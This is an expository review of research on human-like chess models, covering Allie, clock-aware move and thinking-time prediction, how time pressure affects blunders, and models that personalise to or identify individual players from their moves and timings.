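Accuracy gives every position the same weight, but a single blunder can decide a game. A model that imitated a strong player perfectly, except for leaving a piece to be taken once every 50 moves, would be only two percentage points less accurate but would lose many of its games. An offline test also returns to the recorded human game after every prediction, so the model never has to play on from its own mistakes. In a live game, its mistakes may lead to positions unlike those it learned from.

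A program can match its opponents' results in a live trial without making the same kinds of errors. It could score 50% against 1500-rated players by mixing excellent moves with blunders that no 1500-rated player would make. Move-matching tests are better at detecting this, so the two kinds of test complement each other. Allie's opponents also chose to play a bot and knew they were playing one, which may have changed how they played.

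### What the players thought

The researchers invited players to fill in a survey after each game. Of those who answered, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The difference was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia. No one in the trial rated a game against an unidentified human, so the survey can't measure how far either program falls short of a real person. The researchers suggest a Turing test, in which players don't know whether their opponent is a program.

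Several players praised the kind of mistakes Allie made. One, rated 1640, wrote that Allie resigned exactly when a human would and became "sort of 'demotivated'" when losing. Others expected it to resign, but it never did. The 86.4% came from positions in human games, so it may not hold for games Allie plays itself.

The most common complaint was that Allie blundered late in the game. A player rated 2038, who had faced the version without search, wrote that it gave away a piece for no visible reason, not just by missing a tactic. However, in the offline test, every model's accuracy rose as the game went on. Both can be true because late positions often have few sensible moves, so the move played is usually easy to predict, but a rare blunder does more damage when there is little time left to recover.

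Allie's inability to see the clock may also have contributed. The researchers removed hurried moves from the test but do not report removing them from the training games. If those moves remained, Allie learned to play endgames from both hurried and unhurried moves without being able to tell them apart. It might then make the kind of blunder people make in time trouble even when it has two minutes left.

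Players also disliked Allie's long pauses when there was only one reasonable move. One described waiting several seconds for it to capture a rook and finish a combination, which a person would have done at once. Averaging quick and slow decisions during training would produce pauses like this. Another player, rated 2004, thought Allie seemed unlike a human when it traded pieces while a full piece behind, because people who are that far behind usually keep the game complicated and hope for a mistake. The same player said they probably wouldn't have suspected a bot in an ordinary game.

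### Allie 2.0

None of the results above apply to Allie 2.0, a different model from 2026. On the 2025 model's code page, *Allie the Chess Bot*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues direct users to a separate repository, chess-v2, for a second version that performs much better, runs faster and supports every Lichess time control, whereas the 2025 model learned only from blitz games.

Marcus (2026), who developed a rival program, reports in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* that Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as its predecessor, and trained on games up to August 2026. It also takes the players' clock times as input, which removes one of the 2025 model's main limitations. However, it still predicts thinking time without reference to the move it will play. Marcus rates it as the best predictor of human moves overall but finds that its playing strength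 differs from the target at low and high ratings.

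## Models that see the clock, 2026

Before 2026, the leading models for predicting human chess moves did not use players' remaining time. Maia and Maia-3 left out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, and the 2025 version of Allie predicted thinking times but received no clock readings. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, published in November 2026, Victor Dziwniel and Tianxiang Lu measured how much this information adds. They trained two nearly identical models, one with time data and one without, and compared both with what people did as their time ran out.

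### Two nearly identical models

Both models use the Chessformer design of Maia-3 and have about 23 million parameters. Dziwniel and Lu added four tokens for time data:

- the time control, meaning the starting time and the increment
- the player's remaining time
- the opponent's remaining time
- the time spent on each of the last eight half-moves, which they call the recent tempo

Each clock token is a mixture of two learned vectors, as ratings are in Maia-3, but the clock tokens follow a logarithmic scale. The difference between 5 and 10 seconds therefore counts about as much as the difference between 5 and 10 minutes.

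The "time-aware" model receives the real values. The "time-blind" model receives the same values for every position, so it has no information about the clocks or the time control. Each model trained for a million steps on Lichess games from 2023 to 2025. The training positions came mostly from players rated 1200 to 2500, in equal numbers from bullet, blitz and rapid games. The test used 1.49 million positions from May 2026, 49% from blitz, 38% from bullet and 13% from rapid.

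Dziwniel and Lu divided the test positions into four levels of time pressure by the share of the starting time the player had left.

| Level | Share of time left | In a three-minute game | Time-aware accuracy | Time-blind accuracy | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | Over 50% | Over 90 s | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 20–50% | 36–90 s | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.81 |
| Pressured | 5–20% | 9–36 s | 59.6% | 58.5% | 1.15 |
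| Critical | Under 5% | Under 9 s | 59.1% | 56.6% | 2.45 |
| All positions | – | – | 56.2% | 55.5% | 0.73 |

Time data raised accuracy by 0.73 percentage points overall and by 2.45 points in critical positions. To check that this wasn't luck, the researchers trained three more pairs of models, with and without time data, from different random starting points and for a quarter as long. The average gains were similar, at 0.61 and 2.36 points, and every model with time data was more accurate than every model without it.

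Only 3.2% of the test positions were critical, so they contributed less than 0.1 points to the overall gain. Most of the gain came from positions where the player was not in serious time trouble. In those positions, the time control and the recent tempo may matter more than time pressure. A player with half the starting time left has 30 seconds in a one-minute game and five minutes in a ten-minute game, and the time-blind model can't distinguish between the two.

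Time data helped more for stronger players. The overall gain was 0.61 points for players rated 1200–1500 and 0.91 points for those rated 2100–2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that stronger players manage their time more deliberately and have more practice at playing fast, which would make their response to the clock easier to learn.

### How much worse people play when short of time

A model can predict the most common moves well and still make too few or too many mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu therefore used Stockfish to measure the quality of people's moves and of moves sampled from each model, in 329,000 positions spread evenly over ratings and levels of time pressure.

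People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move in comfortable positions and 136 in critical ones. The time-aware model stayed within a few centipawns of people at every level. In critical positions it lost 1.4 more than they did, which is within the margin of error. The time-blind model lost 14.9 centipawns less than people did in critical positions. It played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who had almost none, as one would expect from a model that has to use the same average policy for hurried and unhurried players.

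The clock can't be the only reason that people's average loss rose by 76 centipawns. Part of the rise must be related to the positions themselves, because the time-blind model lost about 121 centipawns per move in critical positions, far more than people lose in comfortable ones. Players usually run short of time late in a game, when one side may already be well ahead, and average errors are larger in unequal positions. The time-blind model may also have learned that certain positions tend to come from hurried games.

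In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) counted people's mistakes in 100,000 positions from blitz games played in April 2026. ChessMimic uses small models to predict moves, thinking times and results, with separate models for each of 14 rating bands. The table gives the share of human moves that lost at least 200 centipawns, which Johnson calls blunders, and the share that lost 100 to 199.

| Time left | Moves | Lost 200 or more | Lost 100 to 199 |
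|---|---|---|---|
| Over 120 s | 70,500 | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| 60–120 s | 17,165 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| 30–60 s | 5,940 | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| 15–30 s | 3,109 | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| 5–15 s | 2,633 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Under 5 s | 655 | 15.0% | 6.2% |

When players had less than two minutes left, the share of moves that lost at least 100 centipawns stayed at about 21%. As the clock ran down, more of these mistakes were large and fewer were moderate. Time pressure seems to make people's mistakes more serious rather than more frequent.

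The blunder rate jumps most at two minutes, when a blitz player is hardly in time trouble. The group with more than two minutes left includes many positions from early in the game, which probably explains much of that jump. In the solved endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate barely rose until players had about ten seconds left.

### Changing the clock while the board stays the same

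To separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the position, Dziwniel and Lu changed the time data and left the board alone. They took 183,426 positions in which the player really had been in time trouble, at either the pressured or the critical level. They ran the time-aware model on each position twice, first with the real time data and then with comfortable clocks and an unhurried recent tempo. Each time, they drew moves from the model's probabilities and scored them with Stockfish. In the critical positions, the blunder rates were:

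| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Time-aware model, real clock | 11.4% |
| Time-blind model | 9.5% |
| Time-aware model, ample time | 9.0% |

The paper does not give its threshold for a blunder, so these rates are comparable with each other but not with Johnson's.

The board, the ratings and the network were the same in both runs of the experiment, so only the change in time data could have lowered the time-aware model's blunder rate from 11.4% to 9.0%. The model therefore can't be matching people in time trouble just by recognising the kinds of positions in which time trouble occurs.

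Giving the model comfortable clocks lowered its blunder rate in these positions by 2.4 points, which removed only about a fifth of its blunders. The positions that people reach in time trouble therefore appear to be error-prone even for a player with plenty of time. In a separate sample that represented all four levels of pressure, the blunder rate rose from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the starting time.

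Johnson ran a similar experiment on 2,800 positions with ChessMimic's move models, whose only time input is how long the player to move has left. When Johnson cut that time from 120 seconds to one, the average loss, weighted by the probability the models gave each move, rose from 88 to 116 centipawns, and it rose in all 14 rating bands. Johnson capped the loss from any single move at 1,000 centipawns. The probability of the most likely move fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and most of the difference went to worse moves. The most likely move still stayed the same in about four out of five positions.

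#### Why this is weaker evidence about people

The models learned which moves players tend to make when short of time, but the shortage may not cause those moves, because some players run short more often than others. Suppose that half of all players with a certain rating play fast and blunder on 8% of their moves, the other half play slowly and blunder on 12%, and the clock makes no difference to either group. Slow players run short of time more often, so they might make up three-quarters of the players in time trouble and a quarter of those with ample time. A model given only the position, the rating and the clock would then learn a blunder rate of 11% for short clocks and 9% for long ones. Changing its clock input would change its predicted blunder rate by two percentage points, although more time would not help any of these players.

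This example is extreme, and the recent tempo gives the time-aware model some information about who plays slowly. But tiredness, distraction or a difficult game could produce the same pattern. Players short of time may also deliberately take more or less risk, which researchers have studied in games from the chess World Cup. Dziwniel and Lu write that their results describe models fitted to Lichess games "rather than human behavior itself", although they call the blunders "clock-caused" in a figure heading.

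*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves when they had more time. There is therefore little doubt that more time helps, but to measure how much, researchers would have to give randomly chosen players different amounts of time for the same positions.

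### Predicting how long people think

Time data improved predictions of thinking time much more than predictions of moves. The average error in predicted thinking time was 2.33 seconds for the model with time data and 3.45 seconds for the model without it.

| Level | People's average | Time-aware prediction | Time-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Moderate | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
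| Pressured | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Critical | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

A bot that followed the predictions made without clock information would take more than twice as long as a person to move in critical positions. In a game with no increment, it would soon lose on time.

Unlike Allie, both models can predict a different thinking time for each possible move. Dziwniel and Lu give every legal move a probability distribution over thinking times from 0 to 120 seconds. The distribution combines a part for the position with parts for the squares the piece moves from and to, so the predicted time can be short for a forced recapture and long for a dangerous sacrifice.

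Knowing the move improved the predictions modestly. The average error was 2.33 seconds when the prediction used the move the person played, and 2.43 seconds when it averaged over the legal moves, weighted by their probabilities. When the researchers removed the parts of the model for individual moves, the error rose to 3.75 seconds. That figure exaggerates the importance of those parts, because the model had learned to use all its parts together.

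Models that see the clock can still fail to predict thinking time well. Johnson trained separate networks to predict it and gave them both players' clocks and the increment. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with people's thinking times, compared with the 0.70 reported for Allie on older games. Johnson thinks the main reasons are that the networks predict ranges of times instead of a single number, and that each one learned from a narrow band of ratings.

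The time-aware model also predicted results better, getting 64.9% right against 60.8% for the time-blind model. It remained poor at predicting resignations. Only 29% of the resignations it predicted happened, compared with 20% for the time-blind model.

### Comparison with Maia-3

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a time-aware model with 79 million parameters, the same size as Maia-3. They compared the two models first on the kind of positions Maia-3's developers had used to test it, then on a larger set that also included the positions those developers had left out.

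| Test positions | Maia-3 | Time-aware model | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without openings or time trouble | 57.5% | 57.9% | 0.42 |
| All blitz | 57.0% | 57.6% | 0.56 |
| Bullet, blitz and rapid | 55.5% | 56.8% | 1.34 |

In critical positions, the time-aware model led Maia-3 by 4.92 points. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, and its training data included almost no time trouble, so the comparison is partly a test of the training data. The two models were also trained for different lengths of time and on different games.

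To find out how much of the lead came from time data, the researchers replaced each position's clock times and recent tempo with those of a random position from games with the same time control. This removed 4.3 points of the 4.9-point lead. That may overstate the contribution of time data, because a model trained with clock readings can do worse when they are wrong than a model trained without them. The two smaller models give a fairer estimate, a gain of 2.45 points in critical positions, which is half of the lead over Maia-3.

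Marcus, who developed the rival program Chessbook-1, also found that Maia-3 does poorly in time trouble. On his own 0-to-100 scale for play in time scrambles, Maia-3 scored 57, while Chessbook-1 and Allie 2.0, which both receive clock readings, scored 84 and 99.

Dziwniel and Lu tested the models only on recorded games, so nobody knows whether people would find the time-aware model more human-like as an opponent. Apart from the accuracy check, the comparisons between the two smaller models rest on a single training run of each, and the large model has no time-blind version to compare it with. Lichess also records clocks only to the nearest second, which is coarse when people spend 1.2 seconds on a move.

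### Why Otter reports a larger gain

*Otter*, a paper by Tarun Kumar S from August 2026, describes a smaller model. Time data raised its accuracy by 2.38 percentage points, more than three times the overall gain of 0.73 that Dziwniel and Lu found. Otter has 15.3 million parameters and trained on 117 million rapid games from 2024. Its developer tested three versions on 1.1 million positions. Accuracy was 47.6% with the position and ratings alone, 52.9% with the last 20 moves added, and 55.2% with the time control and clock data as well.

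Again, Otter most likely gained more because it had more room to improve. Even with earlier moves added, its accuracy was slightly below the 53.3% reported for Maia-2 on other rapid games. The effect of earlier moves supports this explanation, since adding them raised Otter's accuracy by 5.2 points, while adding previous positions to a small Chessformer model raised that model's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Both additions therefore helped Otter more than three times as much as similar ones helped Chessformer models.

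About three-quarters of Otter's games gave each player ten minutes with no increment. Players are down to their last few seconds less often in such games than in bullet, so if the gain came mainly from extreme time pressure, it should have been smaller for Otter.

Otter's developer also added the time control and the clock data together, so the 2.38-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of being short of time. Neither does Dziwniel and Lu's 0.73-point gain, because their time-blind model lacked the time control too. But their gain grew as time ran out, while *Otter* gives no results by time remaining. Otter's gain was between 2.06 and 2.54 points in every rating group, which its developer takes as a sign that time pressure affects players of all levels. It could also come from something else that the model can infer from the clock, such as how far the game has progressed.

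According to the paper, all earlier models of human chess systematically underpredict blunders. This is true if a model's most probable move is taken as its prediction, but it need not be true of the model's probabilities. Dziwniel and Lu picked moves at random according to those probabilities and came within 0.2 points of people's blunder rate in time trouble.

Siu and Istead built UniMaia from a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero and a language model that reads a written description of the game. They trained one version with descriptions that included the time control, the remaining time and the delay before the previous move. On 25,000 positions from Lichess games, this version correctly predicted 54.8% of moves without these details and 55.5% with them. The gain of 0.7 percentage points is close to the 0.73 that Dziwniel and Lu measured.

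On 25,000 positions from tournament games, the same details lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 58.7%. The model was trained on clock times from online games, which are usually much faster, so it may have interpreted the slower tournament clocks incorrectly. Siu and Istead also found that small changes in wording can noticeably alter its predictions, which might explain some of the drop.

### Recognition and calculation

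Psychologists have long used fast chess to study how much of a player's skill comes from recognising familiar patterns and how much from calculating ahead. Burns (2004) reasoned in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* that five-minute games leave little time for calculation. If players still perform about as well relative to each other as in slow games, most of the difference in their skill must come from fast processes such as recognition.

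Burns studied three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had less than 5% of the normal time. Their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Fast play narrowed the differences between players, but less so among stronger ones, as Burns had predicted would happen if search matters less to the differences between top players.

Other researchers have challenged both steps of this argument. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) compared games at different speeds on an online server and in world championship matches. Skill differences predicted results less well in faster games, and the study concludes that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the assumption that blitz players can't calculate. If they can, a high correlation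 between performance in fast and slow chess may partly reflect skill at calculation.

The clock-aware models' predictions are consistent with the view that fast processes produce most moves. When Johnson cut the clock from two minutes to one second, the predicted move usually stayed the same. This does not show how people found those moves, many of which may be obvious at any speed. Calculation may still matter to results, since one large blunder can lose a game.

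It is unclear from the models whether strong players depend less on slow thinking. In Johnson's experiment, a short clock raised the expected loss by 42 centipawns for players rated below 1000 and by 23 for those rated 2200 or above. The stronger players' expected loss was also smaller to begin with, so their proportional rise was slightly larger, at 38% compared with 32% for the weakest group.

### Thinking longer when it pays

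Players also decide for themselves how to spend their time, and Russek and colleagues tested whether they spend it where it is most useful. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million Lichess games played in 2019. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish prefers after looking one half-move ahead with the best move it finds in a search to depth 15. They then defined the benefit of thinking as

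benefit = U(best move after a deep search) − U(best move after a shallow search)

Here U is the deep search's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. If the shallow search chooses a move with a 40% chance of winning and the deep search finds one with a 70% chance, the benefit is 0.3.

People thought longer in positions with a larger benefit at all 11 time controls in the study. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger for higher-rated players. It describes averages much better than single moves. Within one player's moves in one game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

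A shallow engine search may resemble the first impressions of strong players more than those of weak players, which could have produced the difference between the two groups. The researchers therefore replaced the shallow search with a Maia model of lower-rated players and repeated the analysis. The result held.

People can't know the benefit of thinking before they have thought, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the value of each candidate move as uncertain, and more so if its score changed a lot between the two searches. The expected benefit is high when several moves might turn out to be best. It predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did, and people thought longer when it was high even if their first choice was right.

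These results support the earlier explanation that people's slower moves are often worse because people slow down in positions where the obvious move is likely to be wrong, and many still miss the better one.

Thinking also has a cost, which Russek and colleagues estimated from how often people won with a given position and a given amount of time left. The cost of spending t seconds is the resulting drop in the chance of winning:

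cost = V(time left, position) − V(time left − t, position)

V is the share of such games that the player went on to win. The researchers used only moves where the opponent had at least 60 seconds left, or 30 seconds in one-minute games, so that the opponent's time trouble would not distort the result. Each additional second spent lowered V more than the one before, and the same number of seconds lowered V more when the player had less time left.

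A player who weighed these costs against the benefits would move faster as the clock ran down. People adjusted less than this. They moved fastest at the beginning and end of the game and slowest in the middle, when they had an intermediate amount of time left. The researchers think players start fast because they have prepared their openings, which an engine-based measure of benefit does not account for. If players also spend too long on moves in the middle of the game, that could be one reason they end up in time trouble.

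## Models of individual players

Some mistakes that look random among players with the same rating may be consistent for each player. If half the players at some rating always fall for a certain trap and the other half never do, a model that doesn't know who is playing can only give the mistake a 50% chance. Researchers have built models of individual players to test how common such patterns are.

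### Retraining Maia on one person's games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 Lichess players rated between 1000 and 2000 who had played at least 20,000 games. For each player, they took Maia 1900 and trained it further on 80% of that player's blitz games. Starting from a network closer to the player's own rating made little difference, but starting from random weights made the predictions much worse. They trained every layer of the network because freezing any of them lowered accuracy.

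They then tested each network on other games by the same player, leaving out the first ten half-moves. On average, the retrained networks were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best of the nine ordinary Maia networks. The researchers also retrained Maia on players with fewer games to see how many the method needs.

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personalised Maia | Difference (pp) |
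|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Retraining the network on a player's games clearly improves its predictions with 5,000 games, but the full gain requires 20,000 or more. With only 1,000 games, retraining makes the predictions worse, probably because the network fits chance patterns in the small sample.

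The gain seems to be specific to each player. The personalised networks predicted other people's moves less accurately than ordinary Maia did, so the extra training had not simply made them better at predicting chess moves in general. Memorised positions can't explain the gain either, because it lasted throughout the game, even though by the 20th half-move fewer than 10% of the test positions had also occurred in the training games.

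The personalised networks also predict moves better than Maia at every level of move quality, from the best moves to serious blunders. Some mistakes that look random within a rating band are therefore habits of particular people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest using the networks to help players train. If a personalised network gives a blunder a higher probability than ordinary Maia does, the player is prone to a mistake that others at least sometimes avoid, so it is probably worth practising how to avoid it.

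For players with 20,000 to 40,000 games, personalisation removed only about 8% to 11% of Maia's wrong predictions. Early attempts to model grandmasters did not produce the same gains. The researchers think this is because the strongest players often choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well.

### Recognising a player from their moves

Each network predicts its own player best, so the networks can also be used to identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 networks on a set of games by one player and picked the network that predicted the most moves correctly. The table shows how often this was the player's own network. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

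| Games available | All moves | After 10 half-moves | After 30 half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A lead of a few percentage points is enough to identify the player over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and the right network predicts 1,650 of them (55%) while every other network predicts about 1,500 (50%). If the predictions were independent, the gap of 150 would have a standard deviation of about 39, and a given wrong network would predict more moves than the right one about once in 20,000 times. With 399 wrong networks, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 2%.

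The researchers also prove a more cautious bound under the same assumption. If the right network is more accurate than the others by a factor of 1 + ε, it wins among n networks with a probability of at least 1 − δ once the number of moves m satisfies

m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

For 400 players, accuracies of 55% and 50%, and 90% certainty, this gives about 19,900 moves. In practice, far fewer were enough.

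When McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players using only moves that had lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 points, accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. People's blunders therefore seem to be at least as distinctive as their other moves. But the 98.3% comes from whole games, so the blunders presumably included opening moves. Someone who has learned an inferior opening move may repeat it in hundreds of games without misjudging the position afresh each time.

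#### One network for thousands of players

This method needs a separate network and thousands of games for every candidate player. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, used a single network instead, adapting a technique for recognising speakers by their voices. Convolutional layers like Maia's turn the boards before and after each move into 320 numbers. A transformer then combines the player's moves in a game into a vector of 512 numbers, and the average of these vectors over many games represents the player.

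During training, the network receives 20 games from each of 40 players at a time. For each game, it computes a similarity S to every player's average vector, and training minimises

−S(own player) + log Σ e^S(player k)

where the sum covers all 40 players. This moves a player's games closer together and further from everyone else's. The trained network can then compute vectors for people whose games played no part in its training. To identify someone, the researchers compared the vector from 100 of their games with vectors from 100 other games by each candidate.

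| Candidates | Whole games | From move 15 on |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players with at least 10,000 games | 98% | 86% |
| 41,184 Lichess players with at least 1,000 games | – | 54% |
| 2,157 players from the top of two sites' rankings | – | 31% |

On the earlier pool of 400 players, the new network identified the correct player 95% of the time from move 15 on, compared with 55% for the personalised Maia networks. It also did well among players with similar ratings, so it was not relying only on differences in playing strength.

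A simple comparison of players' openings, defined as their first five moves, identified 93% of the 2,844 players. The same comparison starting at move 15 identified about a quarter of them, far fewer than the network did.

The opening still influences the vectors after the first 14 moves are removed, because it affects where the pawns and pieces stand later. When the researchers plotted the top-ranked players' vectors, computed only from later moves, players with the same favourite first move appeared close together. The researchers also split individual players' games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for one player's two sets of games were as far apart as those of different players. The 86% therefore partly reflects recognition of openings, though it is unclear how much.

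### From 5,000 games to 20

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Maia4All, which adapts Maia-2 to a new player using about 20 of that player's games. It does this by first learning how players with many recorded games differ from one another.

The researchers chose 100 very active players at each of Maia-2's 11 rating levels and called these 1,100 players prototypes. They replaced the vector shared by everyone at a rating level with a personal vector of 128 numbers for each prototype, then retrained the whole model on the prototypes' games. This made the model's predictions more responsive to differences between individuals.

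A second network compares a new player's moves with those of the prototypes and selects the most similar prototypes. The player's starting vector is an average of the selected prototypes' vectors, with more weight given to the closest matches. Training then adjusts only the 128 numbers in this vector to fit the player's own moves. The rest of the model stays fixed, which makes overfitting a small sample less likely.

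Tang and colleagues tested this on 110 players who were not among the prototypes. The table shows the results with 800 positions (about 20 games) from each player.

| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 without personal data | 51.5% | 4.53 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector, no prototypes | 51.9% | 4.50 |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 4.42 |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 4.30 |

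With about 500 games per player, accuracy rose only to 53.7% and perplexity fell to 4.23, so most of what this method can learn about a player comes from the first few games.

Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than retraining Maia, because it needs 20 games instead of 5,000. That ratio fairly compares how many games each method needs before it starts to help. However, Maia4All gained about 1.8 points over Maia-2, while retraining on 20,000 games or more gained 4 to 5 points over Maia.

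Part of Maia4All's gain may also come from a better estimate of the player's strength. Maia-2 treats everyone rated 2000 or above alike, and 20 games can show whether such a player is closer to 2000 or 2500. When plotted, the starting vectors fell roughly along a line from weaker to stronger players. But the moves must carry information about more than strength, because the matching network picked the right person out of the 1,100 prototypes 89% of the time from 800 positions, with the first ten half-moves of every game left out.

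### Separating style from strength

Matilda, the system built on Maia-3, tries to keep the two apart. Carlson (2026), in *Elo-Disentangled Player-Style Embeddings for Human Chess via a Rating-Conditioned Residual Move Model*, describes the first version. A base model combines the probabilities from Maia-3 with engine scores to predict what a typical player of a given rating would do. Carlson then freezes this model and adds a personal term:

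score(move) = base score + s × √d × (move vector · player vector)

Both vectors have length 1 and contain d = 32 numbers, and s is a learned scale. The base score already reflects the player's rating, so the player's vector can improve the predictions only by capturing how that person's play differs from typical play at that rating. If two moves have equal base scores, the one that better fits the person's habits gets a higher probability.

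To test the separation, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from their vectors. The predictions explained 6% of the variation in ratings in the first version and 12% in a later one, so the vectors contain little information about strength.

In the first version, engine scores and other additions seemed to raise the base model's accuracy from 57% to 68%. But that test covered only a short list of candidate moves, and Carlson added the person's actual move whenever it was missing. The later version gives probabilities to all legal moves and never adds the actual move. On its test positions, accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 61.5% across all ratings, although the gain was about seven points for players rated 3000 or above.

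The style vectors add even less. For players rated 2500 or above, they lowered the cross-entropy from 1.070 to 1.066 and left accuracy at 62.8%. Cross-entropy fell most in the first ten half-moves, by 1.35%. Among kinds of move, it fell most for castling and quiet pawn moves, which are closely tied to a player's openings.

The vectors improved predictions by 0.6% when players had over a minute left and made them 0.3% worse when players had under ten seconds. Carlson suggests that style disappears in time trouble. But players usually run short of time late in the game, when the vectors help little anyway, so time pressure may not be the cause.

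Carlson also fitted vectors for club players who were new to the model. Ten moves made the predictions worse, about 60 moves (roughly two games) were enough to break even, and 500 moves improved them by 0.94%. But when Carlson started from the average vector for the player's 250-point rating band, predictions improved by 0.81% without any of the player's moves, so information about a group was enough to get most of the benefit. The drawback was that the vectors now explained 48% of the variation in ratings. Maia4All also starts from other players' vectors, so this result supports the suspicion that some of its gain comes from information about players' strength.

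Matilda's small gains may understate how much personal style people have. Maia-3 already uses the previous seven positions, which may reveal something about the player. A vector of 32 numbers also allows far less adjustment than retraining an entire network. In the first version, a player's vector stopped changing after about 100 moves, which suggests that it had no room for further detail.

### Natural variation

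A model gets the highest move-matching score by always choosing the player's most common move, so a worse imitation of the player can outscore a better one. Suppose a player opens with the king's pawn in 60% of games and the queen's pawn in 40%. A model that always plays the king's pawn matches 60% of these choices, but one that picks between the two at random in the player's proportions matches only 52%.

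Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore propose comparing whole distributions of moves with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a player's distribution P and a model's distribution Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ∥ M) + ½ D(Q ∥ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in Allie's search. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the model that varies its moves as the player does scores 0, and the one that always plays the king's pawn scores 0.24.

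Middlegame positions rarely recur, so the researchers can't compare distributions one position at a time. Instead, they describe each move by the boards before and after it, reduce this description to two numbers, and use those numbers to place the move on a 15 × 15 grid. The divergence compares how often the player's moves and the model's moves land in each cell.

The researchers tested the measure on 16 leading players of the 20th century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. They then gave Maia-2 a personal vector for each player and also tried adding a search with 100 explorations.

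| Moves compared with the player's other games | Accuracy | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own moves in the test games | – | 0.046 |
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search nearly halved accuracy but brought the model's distribution closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy does not fully measure style, though they warn that search and compression may just smooth the distributions.

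That warning is important because the grid ignores which move belongs to which position, so a model can get the overall distribution nearly right while choosing the wrong moves. The models also moved from positions in the players' own games, so half of each description was correct whatever the model played. Comparing the models with a program that plays random legal moves would show how much this matters. Adding search also lowered accuracy by much more than the 5 to 10 points Maia lost with search in 2020, so the search may have been poorly tuned. Log-likelihood already allows for natural variation and scores each move in its own position, but the researchers note that models with search don't provide directly comparable probabilities.

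Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against people outside the group. The models then played one another, and Hanna compared the distributions of their openings and results, which are easier to interpret, with those from 1,609 real games between the grandmasters.

Replacing the rating vector with a personal one mainly brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. A personal adjustment to the five most likely moves, of the same form as Carlson's, mainly improved the choice of openings. With the second method, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned identities to the eight players, and the correct assignment matched the real openings best. The models had clearly learned something about the individual players, but the strongest evidence again concerns openings.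 The models also used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely, so their games are of little use for studying the grandmasters' mistakes.

### Recognising a player from the clock

The time players spend on each move is distinctive too. In *Fingerprinting Chess Players by Their Move Timings*, a personal project published in December 2026, the programmer Andrew Healey used small transformers to identify players by how long they think. Healey trained the models on games by 3,952 players, then tested them on 1,490 different players from Chess.com who all held titles such as grandmaster or international master. For each test player, Healey made one vector from 20 earlier games of three-minute blitz and another from 20 later games, and checked whether the two were closest to each other.

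| Information given to the model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Thinking times and clock only | 34.1% |
| Moves only | 51.5% |
| Both | 75.5% |

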